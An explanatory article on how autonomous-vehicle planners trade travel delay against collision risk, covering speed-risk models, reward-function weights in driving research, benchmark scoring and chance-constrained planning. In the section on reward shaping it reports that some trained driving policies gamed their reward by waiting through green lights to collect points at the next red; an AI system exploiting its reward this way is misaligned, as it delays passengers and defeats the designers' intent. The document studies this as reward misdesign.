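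### The speed with the lowest total cost

Given a price for time and a price for risk, an engineer can calculate the cheapest speed for a road. Let *w* be the value of an hour, *V* the value of a statistical life and *r(v)* the risk of a death per kilometre at speed *v*. The cost of driving one kilometre is

C(v) = w/v + V·r(v).

The first term falls with speed and the second rises. The standard empirical model of how fast it rises is the power model, which the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson introduced in 1981. If the speed of traffic changes from *v₀* to *v*, the number of accidents is multiplied by (v/v₀)^k. For fatal accidents, the rule of thumb is *k* = 4, so driving 10% faster means about 46% more of them. Nilsson's thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model*, tested the model and found it valid for both fatal and injury accidents. Elvik (2009), in *The power model of the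 relationship between speed and road safety*, fitted it to 526 estimates from 115 studies and found that it described them well, with smaller effects in urban areas.

Setting the derivative of *C* to zero gives the cheapest speed, where time saved and risk added balance as in the earlier model of drivers' choices:

w/v = k·V·r(v).

With *k* = 4, the time cost of a kilometre should be four times its risk cost. If it is less than that, the vehicle is going too fast. Solving for the speed gives

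v* = v₀·[w / (k·V·r₀·v₀)]^(1/(k+1)),

where *r₀* is the risk at *v₀*.

Van Benthem gives fatal accident rates for three kinds of road in Oregon in 1985–87, when all three had a 55 mph limit. The table below combines these rates with the 2024 prices, assuming that traffic moved at 55 mph, that *k* is 4 and that each fatal accident killed one person. The last column uses van Benthem's average of about 1.7 people per vehicle.

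| Road | Fatal accidents per 100 million miles | Cheapest speed, driver alone | Cheapest speed, 1.7 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural interstate | 0.82 | 54 mph | 60 mph |
| Other main rural road | 3.76 | 40 mph | 44 mph |
| Urban highway | 0.46 | 60 mph | 67 mph |

One speed limit did not suit all three roads. The other main rural roads were more than four times as deadly per mile as the interstates, and their cheapest speed was about a quarter lower.

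The cheapest speed is fairly insensitive to the prices because the formula takes a fifth root. Doubling the value of a statistical life lowers it by only 13%. The number of people in the vehicle matters about as much. An empty robotaxi on its way to a pickup carries nobody whose time counts, so under this formula it should drive very slowly unless the engineer includes the waiting customer's time.

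The exponent *k* is uncertain. It is usually taken to be 4, but Ashenfelter and Greenstone's figures, a 4% rise in speed and a 35% rise in the death rate, imply a value of nearly 8. That would lower the cheapest speed on the rural interstate from 54 to 50 mph for a driver alone.

Elvik's *A re-parameterisation of the Power Model* addresses the problem that the exponent seems to depend on the initial speed. Cutting speed by a quarter from 100 km/h has a different proportional effect on accidents from cutting it by a quarter from 20 km/h. An alternative is an exponential model, in which accidents change by a factor of e^(β(v − v₀)) when speed changes from v₀ to v. The exponent at any speed is then β·v, so if it is 4 at 100 km/h, it is only 1.2 at 30 km/h. *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik and Vadeby, 2018) found that both models fit the data very well,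 and that the relationship is the same for an individual driver as for the average speed of traffic. A planner needs the result for individual drivers because it controls only one vehicle.

### Fourteen seconds beside the parked cars

Neither curve helps much on the street with parked cars, because the risk there depends on whether the vehicle can stop before it reaches a child. That risk changes abruptly with where the child appears. But the engineer can still use the two prices to estimate how much risk a slower speed would have to remove to justify the added travel time.

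Assuming a sight distance of 5 m instead of 10 m delays one passenger by 14 seconds. At $21.80 an hour, that delay costs 8.5 cents. If preventing a death is valued at $13.7 million, the delay is worth accepting when it lowers the chance of a death by at least 6.2 in a billion per passage. Using $14.2 million instead hardly changes this threshold.

Each further slowdown must prevent more risk to justify the added delay. Going from an assumed 5 m to 2 m adds another 35 seconds and must reduce the risk by a further 15 in a billion. The last step, to 1 m and walking pace, adds 53 seconds and must reduce it by another 23 in a billion. By then the vehicle is so slow that there is probably little risk left to remove.

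At the American average of one death per 100 million miles, driving 200 m carries a risk of about 1.2 in a billion. For slowing down to cut the risk by 6 in a billion, the street would have to be about five times as deadly as an average road, and the slower speed would have to remove all of the danger. That seems unlikely at three in the morning but quite possible outside a school at the end of the day.

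It is hard to say anything more definite than "quite possible". The US Department of Transportation (2024) tells applicants for road funding to estimate safety benefits from the site's crash history, typically over three to seven years. If 1,000 vehicles a day used this street, a risk of 6 in a billion per passage would mean about one death every 440 years. Seven years of records would almost certainly show no deaths, whether the true risk was half that or ten times as high.

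A fleet can learn more by counting close calls. Suppose that one in fifty children hit at 28 km/h dies. Slowing down is then worth the 14-second delay if, more than once in about 3.2 million passages, a child steps out between 5 m and 10 m ahead, too late for the faster car to stop. At that break-even rate, a fleet making 100,000 such passages a day would encounter such a child about once a month. Within a year or two, it could find out whether the real rate was well above or below that. It would still need another source for the one-in-fifty figure.

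### Can small delays add up to a life?

Many people dislike this arithmetic however carefully an engineer does it, and Hauer (1994), in *Can one estimate the value of life*, takes their discomfort seriously. He starts from an analysis of whether to replace stop signs with yield signs, which save time but may cause more deaths. The analysis valued a life at $1.5 million and an hour at $6.71. A fatal crash takes away an average of 37.3 years of life, or about 327,000 hours. The same amount of delay, spread across many drivers, would be worth $2.2 million. The analysis therefore treated the delay as a greater loss than the death, although most people would disagree.

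Today's official prices reverse that result. The same 37.3 years of delay now cost about $7.1 million, roughly half the $13.7 million value of a statistical life. But waiting time is priced at double the rate, which raises the cost to $14.2 million, so Hauer's example still holds for people waiting at the kerb.

The conclusion depends on adding up small delays, which seems right for a planner. Some researchers have suggested that savings as short as 14 seconds may be worth almost nothing, since nobody can do much with them. The US Department of Transportation nevertheless values each minute equally, because it sees no persuasive evidence of where such a threshold would lie and because every large change in travel time consists of many small ones. A robotaxi that slows down on twenty such streets delays its passenger by nearly five minutes, and an engineer who priced the delay on each street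 at zero would miss all of it. A risk of 6 in a billion is also too small for anyone to notice, so someone who refuses to add up the seconds has no obvious reason to add up the risks.

Hauer objects mainly to pricing the risks. The economist Thomas Schelling had argued that people can't put a price on their own death but can put one on a change in its probability. Hauer thinks this solves nothing, because if people can't have preferences about consequences they won't be alive to experience, making those consequences improbable doesn't give them preferences. People will answer surveys and econometricians will interpret the answers, but in his view the resulting numbers don't measure real preferences. He suggests that something like a ballot or a jury would make a public decision more legitimate.

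The research on drivers partly supports him. People who can barely perceive the risk of a trip are unlikely to have a settled price for a one-in-a-billion chance of death. Yet they buy safer cars and ask for higher pay in dangerous jobs, so they probably have real preferences about larger risks, and the price for a tiny risk is an extrapolation from those preferences.

A ballot would also set an exchange rate between travel time and risk. A jury that chose 19 km/h for the parked-cars street would accept 14 seconds of delay per passage for whatever risk that speed removes, even if no juror calculated the rate. The votes of 1987 were a kind of ballot, and they implied a rate of 125,000 hours per life. Hauer could fairly answer that he wanted a legitimate decision rather than a better rate.

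### Injuries, other people and the cars behind

The calculations so far count only deaths, but a collision at 28 km/h is much more likely to injure a child than to kill one. The US Department of Transportation values injuries on a six-point scale from minor to not survivable. Van Benthem uses simpler categories, in which an incapacitating injury costs about 4% as much as a death and a lesser injury about 1%. At those ratios, the 14-second delay is justified if it prevents one incapacitating injury in 7 million passages, or one lesser injury in 1.7 million. An average human driver has an injury accident of any severity about once in 7.5 million passages of this length. On a street several times as dangerous as average, preventing injuries could alone justify the slower speed.

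Van Benthem also shows how much the answer can change when an analyst counts more effects. He studied speed limit increases in California, Oregon and Washington, where raising the limit by 10 mph led to 34–60% more fatal accidents. For the 1987 increase in Oregon and Washington, he calculated how low the value of a statistical life would have to be for the benefits of the higher limit to exceed its costs.

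| Costs included | Highest value of a statistical life at which 65 mph pays (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Deaths in accidents | $5.08 million |
| … and non-fatal accidents | $3.70 million |
| … and fuel and climate damage | $2.78 million |
| … and harm to infants and unborn children from pollution | $1.96 million |
| … and harm to adults from pollution | $0.87 million |

He used a value of about $7.4 million, so the higher limit failed in every row. He concludes that the best limit was probably a little below 55 mph. The pollution estimates are uncertain. The first two rows are the most relevant to an electric robotaxi because it has no exhaust.

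A driver who considered only their own costs would have gained from going faster at any value up to $6.02 million. Much of the difference comes from harm to other people. It is larger on the parked-cars street, because the passenger saves the time while the pedestrian bears nearly all the risk. A company that priced only what its customers would pay for would drive too fast on that street.

Delay to other road users, by contrast, increases the risk reduction needed to justify the slower speed. If two cars with one person in each are stuck behind the robotaxi, three people lose 14 seconds, and the slower speed has to reduce the risk by about 19 in a billion instead of 6. The Department has no standard price for unreliable journeys, so the calculation also leaves out the cost to a passenger who sets off early in case the street is slow that day.

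## How much delay does a planner's scoring function trade for safety?

A planner can trade delay for safety without pricing either in dollars. Most planners choose a trajectory by its score, which is usually a sum of terms such as travel time, collisions and comfort, each multiplied by a weight the engineer sets. The score is called a cost function if it adds up bad things for the planner to minimise, or a reward function if it adds up good things to maximise, and multiplying by −1 turns one into the other. Reward functions are the usual form in reinforcement learning, where software drives in a simulator and gradually changes its driving policy to collect more points.

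The simplest cost function is the optimiser's rule from earlier, with a separate weight on each term:

J = c·t + C·p,

where *t* is travel time in seconds, *p* is the probability of a collision, *c* is the penalty per second and *C* is the penalty per collision. Waiting an extra Δt seconds lowers the total if it cuts the collision probability by Δp and

C·Δp > c·Δt.

The exchange rate is therefore *C/c* seconds of delay per collision avoided, even if no one chose it deliberately. If an engineer sets *c* to 1 and *C* to 1,000 only because 1,000 seems large, one collision counts the same as about 17 minutes of delay. On the street with parked cars, the 14-second delay would then be worth accepting only if it prevented at least one collision in every 71 passages.

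### Weights in published research

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving to see which reward functions researchers had chosen. They studied ten of the papers in detail and wrote to the researchers to fill gaps in the published descriptions.

One of the ten, by Isele and colleagues (2018), trains a car to cross intersections where something blocks its view. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. The penalty for a collision therefore equals the penalty for 200 seconds of waiting. At that rate, a 14-second delay has to cut the chance of a collision by 7 percentage points to make up for the points it loses.

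LeTS-Drive (2019), a system for driving through crowds, sets its collision penalty more carefully, making it larger for faster impacts. It subtracts 1 point for each second of travel and 1,000·(v² + 0.5) points for a collision at *v* metres per second. At 28 km/h, the speed at which the car in the earlier example hits the child, the penalty is about 61,000 points, equivalent to 17 hours of delay. If one in fifty children hit at that speed dies, the official American prices in the previous section imply about 12,600 hours of delay per collision, counting only deaths.

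Knox and colleagues first compared the score for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway with the score for leaving the car parked. Nearly everyone would rather leave it parked. The comparison was possible for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher. In one of the seven, a car travelling at 30 km/h earns a point every tenth of a second and loses one point for crashing, so on a 1 km route the drive that crashes scores 599 and the parked car scores 25. Another of the seven was for a racing video game, which shouldn't be expected to meet road safety standards.

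### The indifference point

A reward function that passes this test may still score driving above staying parked when the policy crashes far too often. Knox and colleagues therefore calculated an indifference point, the collision rate at which the two score equally. Above that rate, staying parked scores higher, so by the function's own standard the policy should not drive.

Take a 10 km trip worth 100 points, with the points earned evenly along the way. A parked car scores 0. A car that crashes halfway has earned 50 points and then loses a penalty of 1,000, for a total of −950. If *q* is the share of trips that end in a crash, the average score is zero when

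100·(1 − q) − 950·q = 0.

This gives 9.5 successful trips for each crash. Adding the half-trip before the crash makes 10 trips, or 100 km, per collision. In general, the tolerated distance per collision is the collision penalty divided by the points earned per kilometre, in this case 1,000 divided by 10. A limit of one collision per 800,000 km therefore requires a penalty of 8 million points.

The two reward functions that had passed the first test did badly on this one. Isele's has an indifference point of one collision per 110 metres, because under it a short turn across the intersection is worth attempting even if the car crashes one time in six. LeTS-Drive's indifference point is one collision per 1.02 km. Even under LeTS-Drive's function, the strictest of the nine, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimated that a legally drunk American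 aged 16 or 17 does.

These figures depend on assumptions about trip length and speed, which Knox and colleagues had to estimate for several of the papers, but no plausible correction would eliminate a gap of that size. The more serious limitation is that an indifference point describes the reward function, not the driving. A car that loses only one point for a crash still has a reason to avoid crashing when doing so loses it no other points, so it may drive very safely on an open road with good visibility. The weak penalty matters where safety and progress conflict, such as beside a row of parked cars.

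The indifference point also doesn't determine the exchange rate between delay and risk. The 10 km example has no penalty for time, so the planner should accept any delay for the slightest reduction in risk. Suppose the engineer deducts 0.05 points per second and the trip takes 20 minutes. With the 8 million point collision penalty, the exchange rate is now 160 million seconds, or about 44,000 hours, per collision. The 14-second delay is worthwhile if it prevents at least one collision in about 11 million passages. But the time penalty leaves the trip worth only 40 points, which moves the indifference point to one collision per 2 million km. Halving the time penalty would double the delay the planner should accept beside the parked cars for the same reduction in risk, but it would also loosen the indifference point to one collision per 1.1 million km, so the engineer has to check both.

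### How the weights came about

The eight teams that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions had all used trial and error. They wrote down a weighted sum, trained a policy, watched it drive and adjusted the weights or terms until they were satisfied. The resulting weights suit a particular learning algorithm, simulator and length of training, and nobody knows how they will work elsewhere. The designers also never had to decide how many seconds of delay they would accept to avoid a collision.

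Many of the terms also had little to do with what anyone wants from a trip. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function included hints about how to drive, such as bonuses for staying in the centre of the lane or for overtaking. Researchers call this reward shaping, and they use it because a learner that gets points only on arrival takes a long time to find out what works. The hints can go wrong, as when a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving over to give a pedestrian more room.

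A reward that hints at how to drive can also cause pointless delay. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a popular reward function that rewards the car for matching a target speed, which is zero at a red light. The lights in their simulator have long red phases and short green ones. Some policies learned to wait through the green light so they could collect the easy reward for standing still at the next red. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still approached green lights more slowly than usual.

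### Why researchers keep the penalty small

Even if 8 million points is the right penalty for a crash, researchers have a practical reason not to use it in training. A policy crashes constantly at the start of training. If it crashes once per kilometre, it gains 10 points and loses 8 million for each kilometre, so it soon learns never to move and stops collecting the experience it needs to improve. Even a policy that crashes only once per 100,000 km would gain 10 points per kilometre and lose 80 to collisions, so it would score higher by staying parked, though it wouldn't learn to drive better that way.

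Knox and colleagues accept that this happens but reject the usual conclusion that the penalty should be lenient. Their reward function is supposed to define good driving, and that definition doesn't change because the learner drives badly. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. In the 10 km example, the penalty would have to stay below ten times the number of kilometres the policy currently drives between collisions, or parking would again score higher than driving. The plan is sensible, but they left demonstrating it to later work.

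Rare collisions also make learning difficult late in training. A policy that crashes once per 800,000 km will probably get through 100,000 simulated kilometres without a crash, so the learner has almost no data about collisions to learn from. Discounting, which most of the surveyed teams used to make learning easier, also reduces the weight of future collisions. Each step into the future lowers the weight of a reward, typically by 1%. With ten steps per second, a collision ten seconds ahead counts for only 37% of its penalty, while the progress the car makes now counts almost in full. Knox and colleagues left discounting out of their calculations, so the trained policies may have had even less reason for caution than the indifference points suggest.

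### What counts as progress?

Progress is also harder to specify than it looks. An obvious measure, the share of the route completed, gives the same average score to a car that always stops exactly halfway and one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues point out that passengers would much rather have a trip cancelled than be left halfway to work. How much the passenger loses also depends on the errand. Someone going to a pharmacy may want urgent medicine or a snack, and the car is unlikely to know which.

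Three years later, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, still found no standard definition. Some researchers reward arrival, some reward speed or distance, and some penalise any departure from a target speed, which is often the speed limit whatever the traffic or weather. A car rewarded for distance can earn points while driving away from its destination. The review also describes a car stuck behind a stationary obstacle. If the car loses points for each second it waits, the total penalty eventually exceeds the penalty for driving into the obstacle. With Isele's weights, this would happen after 200 seconds.

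Knox and colleagues suggest exploring a score measured entirely in money, as the change in expected profit or loss for everyone the trip affects. The engineer could then add up the terms without inventing weights, pricing a death at the value of a statistical life. The paper does not build such a function.

Using money would give the engineer a defensible exchange rate for deaths, but the score could still tolerate frequent collisions. Suppose a robotaxi trip is worth $2 per kilometre more than it costs to provide, and the average collision is a scrape that costs $10,000. The score would accept a car that had one collision every 5,000 km. Most passengers would call that a terrible driver, so either the $10,000 leaves out something people care about, such as fear, or people hold a standard for driving that isn't based only on the cost of damage.

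### Weights from stated values

*Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) starts from values and works towards the scoring function. Value sensitive design is a method for turning human values into engineering specifications over repeated rounds of design and testing. The team applied it to driving past a pedestrian crosswalk that the car can't fully see, with safety, legality and mobility as the values. They tested their speed controller on a real vehicle on a closed course.

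The weights appear in a preprint from a few months earlier, Thornton (2018), *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*. A large vehicle stands in front of a crosswalk on a two-lane road, modelled on one at Stanford. The car earns 100 points for reaching the end of a 60-metre path. It loses 50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian, and 5 for exceeding 6 m/s (22 km/h) when it can't see one crossing. The controller continually updates its estimate of the probability that someone is on the crosswalk, based on how much of the road is hidden from its sensors and whether they have detected anybody. It then picks a speed between zero and the full desired speed.

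Each term has a clear purpose, but its size is harder to justify. A car that fails to yield, takes the 50-point penalty once and finishes the path scores 50 points more than a car that never sets off. The reward also includes no penalty for time, so it does little to specify how long a passenger should wait for a pedestrian who may not exist.

In a simulation with a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, a simpler controller that slowed in proportion to the hidden area sped up again too early and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The controller with the reward function slowed to about 2 m/s. Because the steering software plans less far ahead at low speed, the car crept up behind the parked vehicle until it had no room to steer around it, which Thornton calls too conservative. Changing the reward function's weights might have helped, but much of the delay came from an interaction between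 the controller and the steering software that the weights don't represent.

The solution method may also have mattered. It assumes that the car will know everything at the next step, so, unlike Engström and Wei's simulated drivers, the controller puts no value on edging forward for a better view.

Thornton's dissertation, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), takes the speed controller through a second round of design. Value sensitive design seems useful for choosing the terms in the score and for noticing when the result conflicts with one of them, but someone still has to set the size of each penalty, such as 50 points rather than 5,000 for failing to yield.

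### Benchmark scores

The 2021 survey covered papers published up to 2020, and researchers have since relied on shared benchmarks that score every planner by the same rules. Three common ones are CARLA, a driving simulator with a public leaderboard; nuPlan, which replays recorded city traffic; and NAVSIM, which scores short planned trajectories against recorded scenes. All three multiply a planner's score by a collision penalty instead of subtracting the penalty from it.

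CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each infraction. On the leaderboard, the factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle and 0.65 for hitting a fixed object. A car that completes the route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that commits no infractions but stops halfway. A parked car scores zero, and these factors can't make a score negative, so a parked car never scores higher than a moving one, no matter how many people the moving car hits.

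The standard nuPlan score for a scene drops to zero if the car has an at-fault collision with a vehicle or a pedestrian, or if it makes almost no progress when the human driver in the recording moved on. Otherwise the score is a weighted average, with 5/16 of the weight on progress compared with the human driver's. The original NAVSIM score also drops to zero for such a collision, and progress has 5/12 of the weight in its average. NAVSIM has no separate requirement to move, so a car that stays parked still gets the 7/12 for comfort and for keeping clear of imminent collisions.

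| | Perfect drive | One at-fault collision with a pedestrian | Staying parked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 100 | 50 (route completed) | 0 |
| nuPlan | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| NAVSIM (original score) | 100 | 0 | 58 |

The last two benchmarks imply an exchange rate between collisions and delay for a planner that otherwise drives well. A nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds. Falling one second behind a human driver who moves at a steady speed loses a fifteenth of the progress, which is 1/48 of the score, while a collision loses all of it. A collision is therefore equivalent to 48 seconds of delay. NAVSIM's horizon is only 4 seconds, and the same calculation gives 9.6 seconds. These rates are so low because a collision can lose at most the score for one short scene and doesn't affect the score for the next.

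Benchmarks affect what researchers build, even though they exist to rank research planners and nobody proposes 48 seconds as a policy for public roads. A team can raise its nuPlan score as much by recovering 20% of lost progress as by preventing collisions in 6% of scenes.

### A simple reward and a collision penalty of one point

*CaRL* shows how a benchmark can shape a reward function. Jaeger and colleagues dropped nearly all of the driving hints and designed a reward that follows CARLA's driving score closely. At each step, the car earns

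(share of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T.

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and cover lesser faults, such as speeding, that the car may have to commit in order to avoid a crash. A collision ends the drive and deducts a further *T* = 1 point, out of the 100 available for the whole route.

This reward function fails the 2021 test because it gives a car 49 points for crashing halfway along the route and 0 for staying parked. A crash loses points mainly because the car can't complete the rest of the route, so the effective penalty shrinks as the car approaches its destination. A crash loses 51 points at the halfway mark but only 6 with 5% of the route to go, even though the pedestrian is hurt just as badly.

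Jaeger and colleagues kept *T* small so that, early in training, the learner wouldn't lose points for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues discussed the same difficulty, and *CaRL* resolves it in favour of learning. The results suggest why, since the simple reward improved with larger batches of training data while the older reward, with its many hints, got worse. When batches were made four times as large, the simple reward's score on CARLA rose from 21 to 38 and the older reward's fell from 34 to 2. After 300 million training samples, a policy trained with the simple reward scored 64 on routes of 1 to 2 km packed with dangerous situations, completing 82% of the route on average. A rule-based planner with inside information about those situations scored 73.

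The team also argues that a perfect drive earns the maximum under both the reward and the benchmark, so learning to maximise one maximises the other. This is true of a policy that can drive perfectly, because almost any sensible weights score a safe arrival highest. But the weights determine what an imperfect policy does when it can't achieve both safety and progress, and a policy that scores 64 is in that position fairly often.

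### Policies with adjustable caution

GIGAFLOW, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains a single driving policy to work with many sets of reward weights. The policy learns by self-play, driving among simulated copies of itself. The reward weights vary from copy to copy, and each copy receives its own as an input, so one may be penalized heavily for a collision and another only lightly. After training, an engineer can make the policy more or less cautious by changing the reward weights it receives, without retraining it.

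GIGAFLOW therefore trades progress against collisions at a range of rates instead of a single one. According to *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), training took ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. At one collision per 800,000 km, that distance would still include about 2,000 collisions to learn from, which eases the problem of rare events. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) cites the main result, more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents where a car collided or left the road.

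That is far better than any of the surveyed reward functions required, but the traffic consisted of copies of the same policy. *SPACeR* (2025), which trains policies to stay closer to human behaviour, warns that a policy trained only to maximise reward may drive unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found some evidence of this in self-play without adjustable weights. Its policies had different at-fault collision rates when driving among copies of themselves than when driving among cars that followed a standard car-following model, and the gap was wider when the reward included extra terms for comfort and lane position. The paper credits GIGAFLOW's varied weights with largely solving this problem, since they expose each driver to many styles of driving. It adds that choosing the range of weights is now a design problem for the engineer.

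*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* tried to reproduce GIGAFLOW with open software, as a step towards driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its policies didn't match the original's performance. Changing the weights still changed the driving as intended, so this adjustment seems to work even in a weaker policy.

A fleet could adjust the collision penalty to drive more cautiously outside a school at the end of the school day than on the same street at three in the morning. But the penalty is only a weight, so doubling it won't necessarily halve the collisions. An engineer would have to run the policy in simulation at each setting and record the collisions and average delay. The results would show how much delay each further reduction in collisions adds in that simulator, and they would depend on how often its pedestrians are programmed to step out from between parked cars.

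## Can the vehicle keep risk under a limit and then drive as fast as it can?

An engineer who wants a particular collision rate from a weighted score has to find the weights by trial and error. It seems simpler to set the largest acceptable risk first and let the vehicle drive as fast as it can within that limit. Tingvall and Lie discuss a similar change for public roads in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, where a predefined risk level would make safety a condition that every road has to meet instead of an item in a benefit-cost calculation.

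For a self-driving vehicle, the problem is to

minimise E[T] subject to P(collision) ≤ ε,

where E[T] is the expected travel time and ε is the risk limit. Engineers call the second part a chance constraint, because it allows a small probability of failure instead of demanding certainty.

### How a planner estimates the risk

The planner first predicts where every other road user might be at each moment of the next few seconds. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) does this with a neural network that outputs a most likely path for each road user, with a normal distribution around it to express the uncertainty. For each candidate trajectory, the planner then works out the area that the vehicle's body will cover and adds up the probability that another road user will be in that area at the same time. It rejects every trajectory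 whose total exceeds ε and picks the fastest of the rest.

Calculating the probability of a collision is difficult. *U-OBCA* (2026) notes that the chance constraint has no explicit formula and uses an approximation instead. A planner can also draw thousands of random positions for the other road users and count the collisions, but this may take too long. A faster method uses only the mean and variance of the predicted position. Its estimate must hold for every distribution with that mean and variance, so it usually overstates the risk.

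Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023), in *RADIUS*, found a closer approximation that is still fast enough to use while driving. Their planner divides the area into small triangles and replaces the probability density in each with a simple curve that never falls below it. In 3,000 random test cases with normal distributions, it overestimated the collision probability by 0.007 on average, compared with 0.177 for the method based on mean and variance.

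Collisions can also happen between the moments that a planner checks. If it checks every half second, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m between checks. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026), which concerns robots in general, found that planners that checked only at separate time steps broke their risk limits more often as the surroundings became more complex. In the most constrained environment, they never kept to the limit.

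### The exchange rate inside a risk limit

A risk limit seems to avoid the question of how much delay a collision is worth, but it doesn't. Mathematicians solve problems of this kind by attaching a multiplier λ to the constraint and minimising

E[T] + λ·(P(collision) − ε).

If T*(ε) is the shortest expected travel time within the limit, then at the solution

λ = −dT*/dε.

λ is the number of seconds the vehicle would save per unit of extra collision probability, the same exchange rate that appears in a weighted score. An engineer can set λ as a weight and then find out the resulting risk, or set a risk limit, which implies a value of λ that the engineer may never calculate.

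Suppose that raising the limit from 2 to 3 in 10 million lets a car turn left 4 seconds sooner at a busy junction. Keeping the lower limit then adds 40 million seconds of delay, or about 11,000 hours, for each collision avoided. At a quieter junction, the same increase might save only half a second, so the delay per collision avoided would be about 1,400 hours.

A fleet that applies one limit everywhere therefore values a collision eight times as highly at the busy junction as at the quiet one. If its cars use both junctions equally often, it could loosen the limit at the busy one, tighten it by the same amount at the quiet one, and save roughly 3.5 seconds per pair of turns without causing more collisions. It could keep making such swaps until λ, and so the value it places on a collision, was the same at both junctions.

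λ is zero when even the fastest trajectory stays within the risk limit. The planner then adds no delay to reduce the risk further, much like the satisficing driver who ignores risk as long as the margin is long enough.

### Left turns at five risk limits

Liu and colleagues tested how the risk limit affects driving in simulated unprotected left turns, where the car has to cross oncoming traffic without a green arrow. Up to four moving cars came through the junction at initial speeds of 43 to 61 km/h. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios ten times at every limit. The last column below is the total time saved divided by the number of extra crashes, both compared with the row above.

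| Risk limit ε | Successful turns | Crashes | Average time to goal | Longest time to goal | Seconds saved per extra crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.9 s | 13.5 s | – |
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 8.8 s | 13.5 s | 116 |
| 0.10 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 8.2 s | 13.4 s | 141 |
| 0.20 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 6.1 s | 10.2 s | 263 |
| 0.50 | 95.6% | 4.4% | 5.9 s | 10.0 s | 6 |

Even the best trade-off in the table saves less than four and a half minutes per extra crash. The official American prices used earlier imply that a collision with a child at 28 km/h is as bad as thousands of hours of delay, so nobody should raise this planner's risk limit above 0.01 on public roads. The figures for time saved per crash are rough, because the times cover only successful turns and the second row contains a single crash.

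The crash rate was also 1.3%, far below the 20% limit. The planner overestimates risk by design, and its sum counts a car twice if it stays in the way for two time intervals. An engineer can use ε to make the planner more or less cautious but can't infer the crash rate from it.

*Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2019) tested an earlier planner on the same manoeuvre in front of one oncoming car, which randomly either carried on or slowed to yield. The planner estimated which the car was doing from its recent movement. The paper compared this planner with simpler ones over 1,000 trials, then repeated the test with lane changes among three slower cars.

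| Planner | Collision-free trials | Average completion time |
|---|---|---|
| **Left turn** | | |
| Treats both behaviours as equally likely | 100% | 9.60 s |
| Assumes the other car will yield | 56.8% | 4.80 s |
| Turns when the other car decelerates | 82.1% | 8.87 s |
| Risk limit of 0.1% | 100% | 8.64 s |
| **Lane change** | | |
| Conservative assumptions | 100% | 26.74 s |
| Risky assumptions | 28.6% | 19.20 s |
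| Risk limit of 0.1% | 100% | 24.67 s |
| Risk limit of 1% | 99.8% | 23.19 s |

The risk-limited planner turned left about a second sooner than the conservative one, without any collisions. Better prediction made this possible without reducing safety. In the lane changes, raising the risk limit from 0.1% to 1% saved 1.48 seconds per trial but led to two failures in 1,000 trials, or about 12 minutes saved per failure.

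Recent planners mostly keep this form and improve the estimate of risk. *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) limits the probability that the vehicle enters a safety margin around human-driven cars. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) minimises expected cost while limiting the collision probability at each time step.

### From one manoeuvre to 800,000 kilometres

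A 1% limit sounds strict for a single left turn, but a vehicle makes risky decisions all day. If each of *n* independent decisions carries a risk *ε*, the probability of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ,

which is close to *n·ε* when the risks are small. Suppose a vehicle makes five risky decisions per kilometre and its maker wants no more than one collision per 800,000 km, the target used in the previous section. It makes 4 million decisions over that distance, so each may carry an average risk of 2.5 in 10 million. At 1% per decision, it would have a collision every 20 km. At the 0.1% of the 2019 planner, it would have one every 200 km.

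These distances hold only if every decision carries as much risk as the limit allows. If only one decision in a thousand came close to the limit and the rest carried almost no risk, a limit of 0.025% would meet the same target. The engineer therefore needs to know how risk varies across the vehicle's decisions before choosing a limit.

The period the limit covers also matters. Liu and colleagues' constraint applies to the horizon of one plan, and each new plan gets a new allowance, although they state a theorem that their vehicle keeps its risk at or below ε "for all time". A car that drives a kilometre at 90 km/h in three-second manoeuvres makes about 13 plans, so with ε at 0.05 the allowances add up to 65%. Huang and colleagues likewise limit the risk up to the planning horizon, which was two manoeuvres ahead in their tests.

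A limit on each time step allows even more risk. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that the risk of a whole trajectory is at most the sum of the risks at its steps. A 1% limit over 50 steps therefore guarantees only that the total is at most 50%. A slow crossing has more steps than a fast one, so the same limit permits more total risk.

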